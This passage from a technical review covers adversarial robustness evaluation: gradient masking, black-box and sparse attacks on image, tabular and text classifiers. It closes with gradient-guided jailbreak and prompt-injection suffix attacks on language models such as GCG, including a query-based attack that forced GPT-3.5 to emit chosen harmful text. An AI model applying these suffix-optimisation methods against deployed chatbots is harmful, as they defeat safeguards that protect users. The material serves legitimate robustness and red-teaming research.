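In the rounding example with δ = 0.03, the program compares the loss at 0.60 (0.47) with the loss at 0.54 (0.97). The estimated slope is −8.3, so the attack darkens the pixel. With δ = 0.01, it would compare 0.58 with 0.56, which both round to 0.6, so the estimate would be zero. SPSA therefore works only if the nudge is large enough to reach past the flat stretch.

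Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that applies JPEG compression to every picture. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 15% against images designed to fool the same network without compression, and 0% against SPSA. They also tested PixelDefend, which uses an image generator to clean up each picture before classifying it. SPSA reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to about 10%. Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in gradient to reduce the accuracy of their own version of PixelDefend to 9%. Since two quite different attacks left almost the same accuracy, PixelDefend probably had little robustness.

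SPSA isn't a stronger attack than PGD in general. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA broke an image that PGD had missed in only 0.2% of cases, and it takes far more computation. When the gradient is good, estimating it from outputs therefore has little benefit except as a check. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) used SPSA as such a check and found 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD, which is evidence against masking.

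*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) doesn't use gradients. It first covers the picture with random vertical stripes, each one pixel wide and as strong as the limit allows. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, changes its colour by the maximum amount, and keeps the change only if the model's score for the correct label drops relative to the highest-scoring wrong label. Unlike plain random sampling, the search therefore builds on its earlier successes. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

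The shape of the changes strongly affects how many queries the attack needs. On a standard ImageNet network, it needed 73 on average, but 401 when the group scattered the same number of changed pixels at random, with random signs.

The group tested Square Attack on two defences, logit pairing and logit squeezing. A logit is the raw score that a classifier gives each label before it converts the scores to probabilities. During training, logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of different images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Other researchers had already broken both defences, but had needed up to 10,000 PGD restarts per image. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, under each attack.

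| Network | PGD, one start | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, logit pairing | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0 | 1.7 | 7.2 |

The PGD attack was restarted 10,000 times on MNIST and 100 times on CIFAR-10, while Square Attack used at most 20,000 queries. A tester who ran PGD from only one start would have measured more than 60% robust accuracy for both MNIST networks, when the true figures were at most 4.1% and 2.6%.

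Square Attack also exposed masking in the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD, which had held up well when the limit applied to each pixel separately. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead limited the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. At a limit of 2.5, PGD left 69.2% accuracy with one start and 36.0% with 100 starts, while Square Attack left 2.4%. So the same network's gradients can be useful under one limit and masked under another. Avoiding gradients isn't enough to make a search strong, though. SignHunter, another black-box search, left 94.9% accuracy because it tried only extreme points of a smaller set of changes.

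### A better-scaled loss and AutoAttack

Often the loss function causes the problem, and a different loss restores the gradient. A network can reach the flat part of cross-entropy just by producing large logits. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change any of the network's answers, but it can reduce the gradient to zero.

Croce and Hein therefore proposed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits:

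DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z_1 − z_3)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label, z_other the highest logit of any wrong label, and z_1 and z_3 the highest and third-highest logits overall. DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". Suppose the logits are 100 for the correct label and 60 and 20 for two wrong ones. The correct label's probability is within about 4 × 10^−18 of 1, so cross-entropy has almost no slope. Dividing all three logits by 100 lowers that probability to 0.47 and makes the slope normal again. DLR is −0.5 in both cases. The formula needs at least three labels, so Mahmood and colleagues had to modify it for ballots, where there are only two.

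Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are PGD-style searches, one on cross-entropy and one on DLR. The other two are Square Attack and a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that moves an input across the boundary between two labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent and shows why Croce and Hein didn't rely on one method.

| Network | Unaltered images | Published robust accuracy | Cross-entropy | DLR | Boundary attack | Square Attack | All four |
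|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, very large logits | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| CIFAR-10, distance-based scores | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| MNIST, trained with PGD | 98.53 | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

On the network with very large logits, the cross-entropy attack broke fewer than 2% of images, and the DLR attack broke about 40%. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes its gradient change abruptly. The boundary attack broke no images on it, while Square Attack did better than any gradient attack. DLR was the most dependable single attack. On every network without random components, it came within 12 percentage points of the best attack,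 while each of the others was more than 58 points behind on at least one network.

Croce and Hein re-measured 49 such networks from recent papers and found that robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The re-measurement also changed the rankings. One CIFAR-10 network had a published robust accuracy of 66.9%, about 20 points above the older network by Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 26.93%, about 17 points below the older network. Croce and Hein also re-measured six networks with random components, averaging 20 gradients at each step for three of them. All six were less robust than published.

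### Warning signs and a counterexample

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest masking:

- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information.
- An attack with no limit on the change still leaves some images unbroken, although it could replace the whole picture.
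- Random sampling finds failures where a gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit on the change doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

In its developers' own tests, thermometer encoding was more vulnerable to a black-box attack than to a white-box one, which is a sign of masked gradients. Images designed to fool a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes another defence with nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. At that limit an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be that robust. The defence's developers had cited the same results as evidence that it did not mask gradients, because accuracy fell as the limit rose.

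Researchers soon began to treat the list as a test, and concluded that a defence was genuine if none of the five signs appeared. But each sign is evidence that an attack is weak, and an attack can be weak without producing any of them. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, a defence that shows none of the five signs. It adds random noise inside a network, and the network learns during training how much noise to add. On a ResNet-50, an image network, with a limit of 4/255 per pixel, PGD left 50.94% accuracy without the noise and 60.60% with it. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, below the accuracy without it. All 16 noisy networks they trained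 had higher accuracy than the plain network under ordinary PGD and lower accuracy under PGD with averaging.

The checklist probably misses the noise because the noise makes the gradient less useful but not useless. PGD still succeeds more often than a one-step attack, but less often than it should. The evidence for this counterexample is incomplete, because Popovic and colleagues ran their own attacks on newly trained networks but relied on the original developers' tests for the claim that the defence passes the checklist. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the test, but say that even this may not catch every case.

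### Whether a better gradient attack repairs the miss

One could object that badly designed attacks, rather than gradient search itself, cause these failures. The best evidence for this view comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who broke all 13 of the defences they took from leading conferences, mostly with ordinary gradient descent on a better loss. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

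The defence with nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 combined many small networks, and its code took exponentials and logarithms that cancelled out mathematically but made the gradient unstable. The group removed these steps and changed the loss, which lowered accuracy at the usual limit from a reported 57% to under 20%. Aiming at each wrong label in turn, with five starts for each, lowered it to below 5%. The network with distance-based scores classifies a picture by finding the nearest of several target points. Dividing its logits by a large constant helped the attack only a little, but moving the picture directly towards a wrong target point left less than 0.5% accuracy.

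Sometimes the search failed because the surrogate loss was wrong, even though the gradient was fine. One defence rejects pictures whose scores change unusually when it adds noise. PGD produces pictures that the network classifies with extreme confidence, which makes them easy to detect, and the defence's developers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for pictures whose logits matched those of a normal picture from another class. When they averaged over noise during the search, the detector caught none of the resulting pictures.

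They also broke k-winners-take-all, a defence designed to defeat gradients. Their plot of its loss showed jumps from one level to another as the input changed by less than a thousandth. The gradient is correct on each level but gives no information about the next, so this defence combines a masked gradient with a rugged loss. Averaging the slope over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the picture smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell from a reported 50% to 0.16%. AutoAttack had left accuracy at 18.50% on a similar network, so even a good standard set of attacks can miss many failures.

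The objection is therefore largely right about image classifiers, but it doesn't help a tester much. Nearly all of the 13 defences had already faced an adaptive attack by their own developers, and those attacks had missed the failures. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have worked on all 13, and concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. The repair also takes a lot of computation. The attack on k-winners-take-all computes 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps, or two million per picture. And a tester learns that a repair was necessary only after it has worked. If every attack fails, the gradient may still be masked in a way nobody has thought of.

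Gradients also weren't always the quickest way to find a defence's weakness. One of the 13 defences combined three networks with heavy randomness, and standard gradient attacks had done poorly against it. Trying a few thousand random changes to each picture reduced its MNIST accuracy to below 50%. The group then found that the model misclassified even unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the model got it wrong.

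### How researchers test image defences now

AutoAttack has become a standard minimum test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that by 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 defended networks. It listed each network's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known accuracy, which may come from a stronger attack. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that such leaderboards excluded defences with random or non-differentiable parts because these are hard to evaluate. Excluding them makes the rankings more trustworthy but leaves out the defences most likely to mask their gradients.

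Researchers have also begun to test the attacks themselves. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which runs attack programs under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to a model's true worst case.

Researchers who propose new defences now usually check for masking, but the checks vary in strength. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress the image, ran a simple and informative check by replacing one defence's gradient with random noise. The attack did about as well as before. The real gradient had contributed almost nothing, so that defence's apparent robustness came from masking.

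*DRIFT* (2025) reports that the gradient of its defence is neither tiny nor huge, and that it agrees closely with slopes estimated from small nudges. This is good evidence that the gradient is correct near each picture. It doesn't rule out a rugged loss, because the rotation gradients in the earlier experiments were also correct.

*Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues that the detector's gradients are not masked, partly because white-box attacks did far better than attacks built on other networks. The reverse result would have been one of the five signs of masking, but the noise-injection defence also lacked that sign. The study did not try a black-box search that queries the detector directly, and it left the full AutoAttack to future work.

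In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that robustness to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. They consider this one of the field's easier problems, because the allowed changes are clearly defined, failures are easy to recognise, and pixels can be changed gradually.

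## Few pixels, table columns and word swaps: choices that cannot be made gradually

In the attacks described so far, the attacker could nearly always take a smaller step, such as making a pixel slightly darker or rotating the picture by another tenth of a degree. Some allowed sets have no small steps, such as when the rules let an attacker repaint 50 pixels, edit some columns of a table, or swap a few words for synonyms. The attacker must then choose which items to change as well as how to change them, and the number of combinations grows very fast. There are more than 10^170 ways to choose 50 pixels from a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture.

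Gradients are less useful here because they predict the effect of a tiny change, while every permitted change is large. PGD also has more difficulty staying within the allowed set. For example, if an attack may alter at most 50 pixels, one attack could repaint pixels 1 to 50 and another could repaint pixels 51 to 100, but the picture halfway between them would have 100 altered pixels.

### Two features that cause a failure only together

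Suppose a model looks at two features, a and b, which are both 0 in the original input and which the attacker may flip to 1. The model's margin, meaning its score for the correct answer minus its highest score for a wrong one, is

m = 1 + a + b − 10ab

The model fails when the margin m is negative. The margin is 1 for the original input, 2 if either feature flips alone, and −7 if both flip. The slope with respect to a is 1 − 10b, which is +1 at the original input, and the slope with respect to b is also +1 there. An attacker who follows the gradient to lower the margin would therefore leave both features alone. The gradient correctly predicts that each single flip raises the margin, but it does not reveal that flipping both makes the model fail.

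A black-box search that flips one feature at a time and keeps only improvements gets stuck in the same place. Trying all four combinations finds the failure, and so does a random search that sometimes flips two features in one step.

The attacker could also let a and b take fractional values during the search and round them at the end. This helps here because both slopes are negative wherever a and b are above 0.1, so a gradient search from any such point ends with both features at 1. But rounding can also make the search miss a failure. Suppose the rules allow only one flip, and flipping a third feature, c, lowers the margin by 1.2. Flipping c alone gives a margin of −0.2, which is the only permitted failure. With fractions, half a flip of a and half a flip of b give an even lower margin of −0.5. Rounding this to one whole flip of a or b gives a margin of 2, so the search misses c and ends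 with a higher margin than it started with.

These problems arise because the features interact. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that a linear model with binary features has no such interactions. An attacker who knows its weights can therefore find the exact worst case by picking the most damaging changes, up to the permitted number.

### A few pixels

The Sparse-RS attack is a random search that changes at most k pixels. It starts with k random pixels and sets each one's red, green and blue values to either 0 or 1. At each step, it swaps some of these pixels for others with new random colours, and keeps the new picture only if the loss falls. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on.

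Croce and colleagues compared Sparse-RS with PGD0, a version of PGD that cuts the changes back to k pixels after each gradient step. On two standard ImageNet networks with k = 50, PGD0 reduced accuracy to 13.0% and 18.8%, while Sparse-RS reduced it to 1.8% and 4.2% with at most 10,000 queries per image. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with k = 24, PGD0 reduced accuracy to 31.3% and 27.3%, and Sparse-RS reduced it to 14.3% and 19.0%.

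Like Square Attack, Sparse-RS builds on partial successes, which matters when searching such a large set. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) illustrates this with a simple model of a 1,024-pixel picture. The attacker may change 20 pixels, and the attack succeeds once those include ten of the 50 helpful ones. A search that ignores which changes helped succeeds at most once in about 70 million steps, while one that swaps a single random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

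When the attacker could repaint one patch of 20 by 20 pixels, a gradient attack did better than the best random search on both ImageNet networks, succeeding on 98.3% and 82.2% of images compared with 87.8% and 79.5%. The colours inside a patch can change gradually, so only its position is a discrete choice.

Zhong and Liu (2024) responded with a better gradient attack, *Sparse-PGD*. It gives every pixel a continuous score, changes only the k pixels with the highest scores, and uses gradients to adjust both the scores and the colours. The cut-off at k has no useful derivative, so the attack ignores it on the backward pass. If the chosen pixels stay the same for three steps, the attack draws new random scores. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks when the attacker may change 20 pixels. Sparse-PGD has two versions, and the table gives the better result for each network.

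| Network | Unaltered images | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a limit on each pixel's change | 84.6 | 21.4 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Trained with a limit on the squared changes | 89.8 | 17.2 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| Trained with a limit on the sum of the changes | 80.7 | 39.8 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| Trained against Sparse-PGD | 84.5 | 78.0 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |

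On the first three networks, the new attack closed or reversed the gap. On the network trained against Sparse-PGD, a tester who used only that attack would have reported 75% robust accuracy, when the true figure is at most 36.2%. Zhong and Liu attribute the overestimate to gradient masking. Computing time doesn't explain the difference, since 1,000 images on a similar network took 59 minutes with Sparse-RS, 42 to 45 minutes with each version of Sparse-PGD, and 750 minutes with PGD0.

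Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count of changed values with a smooth approximation. A change of size x counts as x²/(x² + 0.001), so a change of 0.5 counts as almost 1 and a change of 0.01 as about 0.09. They report that this gradient attack outperforms all competing sparse attacks, but they gave Sparse-RS only 2,000 queries, a fifth of what its developers had used. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* finds that, on a set of CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, σ-zero and PGD0 left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images unbroken as Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS did together. Part of that gap may arise because σ-zero aims to find the smallest number of changes rather than to succeed within a fixed limit.

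The same 2026 paper explains why gradients mislead a search over whole pixels. If g is the gradient at one pixel and v the change in its colour, the predicted change in the margin is g · v. The true change Δm satisfies

|Δm − g · v| ≤ λC/2

where C is the number of colour channels and λ measures how quickly the gradient can change. This bound is for a change across the full colour range, and it falls with the square of the size of the change. Shrinking a change to 8/255 of the range makes the predicted effect about 32 times smaller, but the bound on the error about 1,000 times smaller. That is why the same gradient can be a good guide for small changes to every pixel and a poor one for large changes to a few.

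The paper also tested these predictions during actual searches. On nine CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On ImageNet it was between −0.21 and 0.04, and on two networks trained against Sparse-PGD it was −0.29 and −0.13. Gradients were better at choosing a pixel's colour. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks, the colour they suggested was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

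The resulting attack, Gradient-guided Random Search, uses gradients to suggest which pixels to swap and which colours to use. It then runs the model on the new picture and keeps the change only if the true loss improves. On 17 of 18 pairings of model and pixel limit, it did at least as well as the best single attack, and either beat Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS combined or came within one percentage point of them. It needed the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, while the combined attack needed up to 70,000. Gradients helped to close the gap only when the search checked each suggestion. When it accepted every suggestion unchecked, the attack failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more images.

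For image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a picture, Song et al. (2026) found in *SegPAR* that a black-box search was competitive with two gradient attacks, PGD0 and Sparse-PGD. This was true even though they counted one query as equal to one gradient step, and a gradient step takes more computation than a query. They suggest that researchers still need to develop stronger gradient attacks designed for segmentation.

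### Table rows that must obey rules

A row in a table may describe a loan application, a web address or a connection between computers. Some columns are fixed, some hold whole numbers or categories, and some depend on others. A hostname, for example, can't be longer than the web address that contains it. If an altered row breaks such a rule, it describes something that couldn't exist, so it doesn't count as a failure of the model.

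*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compares two ways of searching for valid failures. Its gradient attack, CAPGD, subtracts a penalty from the loss for every broken rule. After each step, it repairs any column whose value must follow from the others. MOEVA, an earlier evolutionary search, combines and mutates a population of altered rows, then selects those that come closest to fooling the model while staying near the original and obeying the rules. CAPGD ran for ten steps, and MOEVA ran for 100 generations of 100 new rows each.

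They tested five network designs on each of four datasets. The table gives percentage accuracy for six of the 20 networks on the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses.

| Dataset and network | Unaltered rows | CAPGD | MOEVA | Both | CAPGD time (s) | MOEVA time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 1 | 75 |
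| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 5 | 124 |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 1 | 49 |
| Intensive-care survival, TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 5 | 77 |
| Botnet traffic, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 4 | 107 |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 | 157 |

CAPGD did better on ten of the 20 networks, MOEVA did better on eight, and they tied on two. Across all the tests, CAPGD broke 477 rows that the other searches missed, and MOEVA broke 953. But on the botnet data, CAPGD broke no rows on any of the five networks. A tester who used only a gradient attack would have reported 96.1% robust accuracy for TabNet, when the true figure was zero.

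The botnet data has 756 columns and 360 rules, far more than the other datasets. A search that follows the penalised loss may get stuck among rows that break the rules, and Simonetto and colleagues suspected that this had weakened an older gradient attack. CAPGD failed on all five network designs, so the rules are a more likely cause than masked gradients in one network, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

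Running CAPGD for 100 gradient steps instead of ten did not change the combined result on any botnet network. Running MOEVA for 1,000 generations instead of 100 lowered accuracy from 40.8% to 0.2% on VIME and from 94.0% to zero on RLN, another of the five designs. A tester who stopped at 100 generations would have concluded that RLN was highly robust, so black-box search can also greatly underestimate failures. Two other networks still had about 95% accuracy after 1,000 generations.

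A better gradient method, CAPGD, closed much of the gap elsewhere. The older attack failed on every loan application for all five networks, while CAPGD reduced one network's accuracy to 0.2%. For the botnet data, the group ran CAPGD first, then MOEVA on the examples where CAPGD had failed. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), which studies large pretrained models for tables, still uses this combination and describes MOEVA as slower but more effective. Gradient attacks designed for tables remain uncommon. Of the 19 that *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews, 13 are adapted from image attacks.

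### Typos and synonyms

With short texts and few permitted changes, a computer can try every combination and find the true worst case. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did this for small networks that classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could make up to three typos, each replacing a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. Each letter had only one permitted replacement, so the 26 letters of "you've seen them a million times" give 26 single typos, 325 pairs and 2,600 triples, or 2,951 variants. The longest sentence had 1,436,026 variants.

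They compared this exhaustive check with HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to estimate which swaps would raise the loss most. The table shows the percentage accuracy for four ways of training the network.

| Training | Unaltered sentences | HotFlip | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| With random typos | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Against HotFlip | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
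| For a certificate | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

Under HotFlip, the network trained against that attack scores slightly higher than the one trained for a certificate, but its true robust accuracy is 47 percentage points lower. Some of the failures HotFlip missed were simple. For example, changing "seen" to "sern" in the sentence above changed the verdict from negative to positive, and a program that tried all 26 single typos would have found this.

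The gaps were smaller in the group's other tests. With up to three synonym swaps, each sentence had at most 5,136 variants, and the network trained against HotFlip had 76.8% accuracy under HotFlip and 74.6% when every variant was checked. On news articles with up to two typos, the figures were 85.5% and 81.6%. Huang and colleagues tried no other gradient attack, so a stronger one might have found more failures. They offered a certificate rather than a better search. It calculates upper and lower limits on each network unit's output for all permitted changes at once, and takes only two forward passes. The limits are too loose to prove much about networks that weren't trained for the certificate.

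Longer texts have too many variants to check exhaustively. If each of 20 words has five possible substitutes, a text has 6^20 − 1 variants, or almost four million billion. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of searching such sets, keeping the permitted swaps the same so that only the search differed. The table shows the results for BERT, an early language model, trained to classify Yelp reviews. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

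| Search | Attack success rate (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| One word at a time, in random order | 72.3 | 279 |
| One word at a time, ordered by gradient | 77.6 | 189 |
| One word at a time, ordered by the effect of deleting each word | 91.9 | 364 |
| Best swap anywhere in the text at each step | 93.2 | 3,668 |
| Beam search, which keeps the eight best texts at each step | 95.6 | 19,810 |
| Particle swarm, which evolves 60 texts at once | 96.6 | 62,346 |

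Gradients only decided the order in which the program tried the words here, and it then chose each substitute by running the model. Even so, deleting each word and observing the result gave a much better order, though it took about twice as many queries. A gradient's size measures the model's sensitivity to a tiny change in a word's embedding, whereas deletion tests a change as large as the swap. Beam search also continues when every available swap makes the margin worse, so it would get past the first flip in the two-feature example.

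Yoo and colleagues ran 15 such comparisons with different models, texts and synonym lists. The gradient order beat a random order in 12 of them, usually by less than four percentage points. But in one test, where BERT predicted whether one sentence follows from another, attacks succeeded on 68.4% of examples with the gradient order and 82.6% with the random order.

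## Token gradients in language models: what they predict and which loss they follow

Attacking a chatbot poses the same problem as swapping words in a film review, but with many more choices. The attacker typically adds a suffix of about 20 tokens to a prompt, and each position can hold any of the tens of thousands of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Many automated attacks use gradients to decide which tokens to try. Their success depends on how well the gradient predicts the effect of a swap and on whether the loss measures what the attacker wants.

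In these attacks the search lowers the loss instead of raising it. The attacker chooses a reply in advance, called the target, and the loss measures how unlikely the model is to give it:

L = −[ln P(y₁) + ln P(y₂) + … + ln P(yₘ)]

Here y₁ to yₘ are the target tokens, and P(y) is the probability of each one given the prompt and the target tokens before it. If a target has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 1.02 and the model produces the whole target 36% of the time.

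### Estimating the effect of a swap

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, trace the estimate behind GCG and similar attacks to HotFlip, the attack that missed many harmful typos in the film reviews. Suppose that one position in the suffix holds the token v, whose embedding is e_v, and that g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. If the attacker replaces v with w, the embedding moves by e_w − e_v. For a small move, the loss changes by about the gradient times the move:

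L(w) − L(v) ≈ g · (e_w − e_v)

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) shows how one backward pass gives this estimate for every token at once. It represents the position as a list x with one entry per vocabulary token, where the entry for v is 1 and the rest are 0. The embedding is then the sum of x_u e_u over all tokens u, so by the chain rule the slope of the loss with respect to the entry for w is g · e_w. The term g · e_v is the same for every candidate in that position, so an attack can rank the candidates by g · e_w alone. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one backward pass gives two million estimates, whereas measuring the same changes exactly would take two million forward passes.

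As with repainted pixels, the estimate is reliable only for a small change, which here means a token whose embedding is close to e_v. Xu and colleagues assume that the true loss can exceed the estimate by at most λd²/2, where d is the distance between the two embeddings and λ again measures how quickly the gradient can change.

For example, suppose each embedding has two numbers, e_v is (0, 0), g is (−1, 0.5) and λ is 2. For a nearby token at (0.2, −0.1), the predicted change is −0.25 and the possible error is 0.05, so the swap is certain to lower the loss. For a distant token at (2, 0), the predicted change is −2 and the possible error is 4, so the swap could raise the loss by as much as 2. An attack that ranks tokens by predicted change would still put the distant token first.

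### Shortlisting and testing

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the estimate only to make a shortlist. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) describes GCG as a two-step loop. The numbers here are from that paper's experiments.

1. Shortlist by gradient. For each of the 20 positions, GCG lists the 256 tokens with the lowest estimated loss, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. It draws 512 of them at random.
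2. Test exactly. GCG runs the model on each of the 512 changed prompts and moves to the one with the lowest true loss, even if that is higher than before. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the best suffix it has found.

ARCA, an attack that Jones and colleagues introduced in 2023, works on one token position at a time. It averages the gradient estimate over several random tokens in that position, so the ranking of candidates depends less on the token already there, and then tests the best candidates exactly. It can also vary the reply along with the prompt, so the attacker doesn't have to fix an exact target.

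GBDA searches over probabilities instead of tokens. It gives every token in every position an adjustable score, draws random mixtures of tokens that are close to a single token, and improves the scores by ordinary gradient descent (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024, *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*). But nothing forces the scores themselves to settle on one token. In a 2023 brute-force test, both ARCA and GBDA often missed failures that existed.

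Geisler and colleagues proposed relaxed PGD as an improvement on GBDA. Each position holds a mixture of tokens whose weights sum to 1. After each gradient step, the program moves the weights to the nearest valid mixture, which sets many of them to zero, and a second projection pushes the mixture closer to a single token. The program then takes the token with the largest weight in each position, tests the resulting text, and keeps the best one found so far. In one run, the method narrowed about 65,000 possible tokens per position to about ten.

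### A gradient shortlist against a random one

GCG tests every candidate on its shortlist, so it could succeed even if the gradient contributed very little. Pandya and colleagues checked this by replacing the gradient shortlist with a random one and keeping everything else the same.

The experiment used 50 examples from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for chatbots. Each example had a user instruction and some accompanying data. An injected order to print one fixed word was added to the end of the data, followed by a 20-token suffix that the attack could change. The attack's target was the fixed word. Both versions of the attack started from the same random suffix and ran for 500 iterations of 512 candidates each. The guided version drew its candidates from the 256 tokens that the gradient ranked best in each position, while the unguided version drew them from 256 random tokens per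 position.

For each example, the group took the lowest loss the guided search reached and subtracted the lowest loss the unguided search reached, so a negative difference means the gradient helped. They repeated the comparison from up to five starting suffixes and averaged the differences for each example. Across the 50 examples, the mean difference was 0.7 with one run each, then −0.1 and −0.2 as they averaged more runs. The standard deviation between examples fell from 8.4 to 3.5 and then 2.5, so when the guided search did much better or much worse on an example in a single run, it was mostly by chance.

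The experiment can't rule out a small benefit. With 50 examples and a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error of the mean is about 0.35, so the data are consistent with any true difference from about −0.9 to 0.5. Lowering the loss by 0.9 makes the target about two and a half times as likely. The test also covered only one injected order and one kind of loss, and it measured the loss rather than the attack success rate.

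Compute doesn't explain the result, because the two versions used almost the same amount. Each round took 512 forward passes for the tests and only one backward pass for the gradient.

The exact tests show why random candidates do so well. The best of 512 random swaps is, on average, better than 99.8% of all possible swaps. If good swaps were twice as common on the gradient's shortlist as among all possible swaps, testing 512 swaps from the shortlist would be about as good as testing 1,024 random ones, which is a modest gain for a search that runs for hundreds of rounds.

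Cardoso and colleagues measured the quality of the estimate directly, on a different task. They searched for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that often corresponds to a recognisable topic or pattern. For 50 features, they took prompts from earlier GCG runs, generated new single-token swaps, and recorded which were improvements.

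Among swaps from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens, improvements were almost as common near the bottom of the list as near the top, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. When the group drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among those the gradient ranked highly. So the gradient's estimate was better than chance but noisy. It also systematically ranked many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, near the very bottom.

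Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, had already called the gradient a "rather weak signal", which they said is why GCG combines it with a greedy search. They inferred this from GCG's design and didn't claim that the gradient was useless. They warned that an attack without it would need more queries, which could be prohibitive because GCG already needs so many.

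Their gradient-free version therefore first tries one random token in every position, then tests further tokens only in the position where this lowered the loss most. They report that this halves the number of queries.

Their main attack also does not use the target model's gradient. It shortlists swaps by measuring their exact loss on a second model that the attacker can run cheaply. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, they tested 8,192 swaps per round on the open model Mistral 7B and sent only the best 32 to GPT-3.5. The attack made GPT-3.5 output the exact harmful text in 79.6% of cases, at a cost of at most ten cents per target. About 28% of the targets needed no search because the starting prompt, which repeated the target, was enough.

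### Searches that use no gradients

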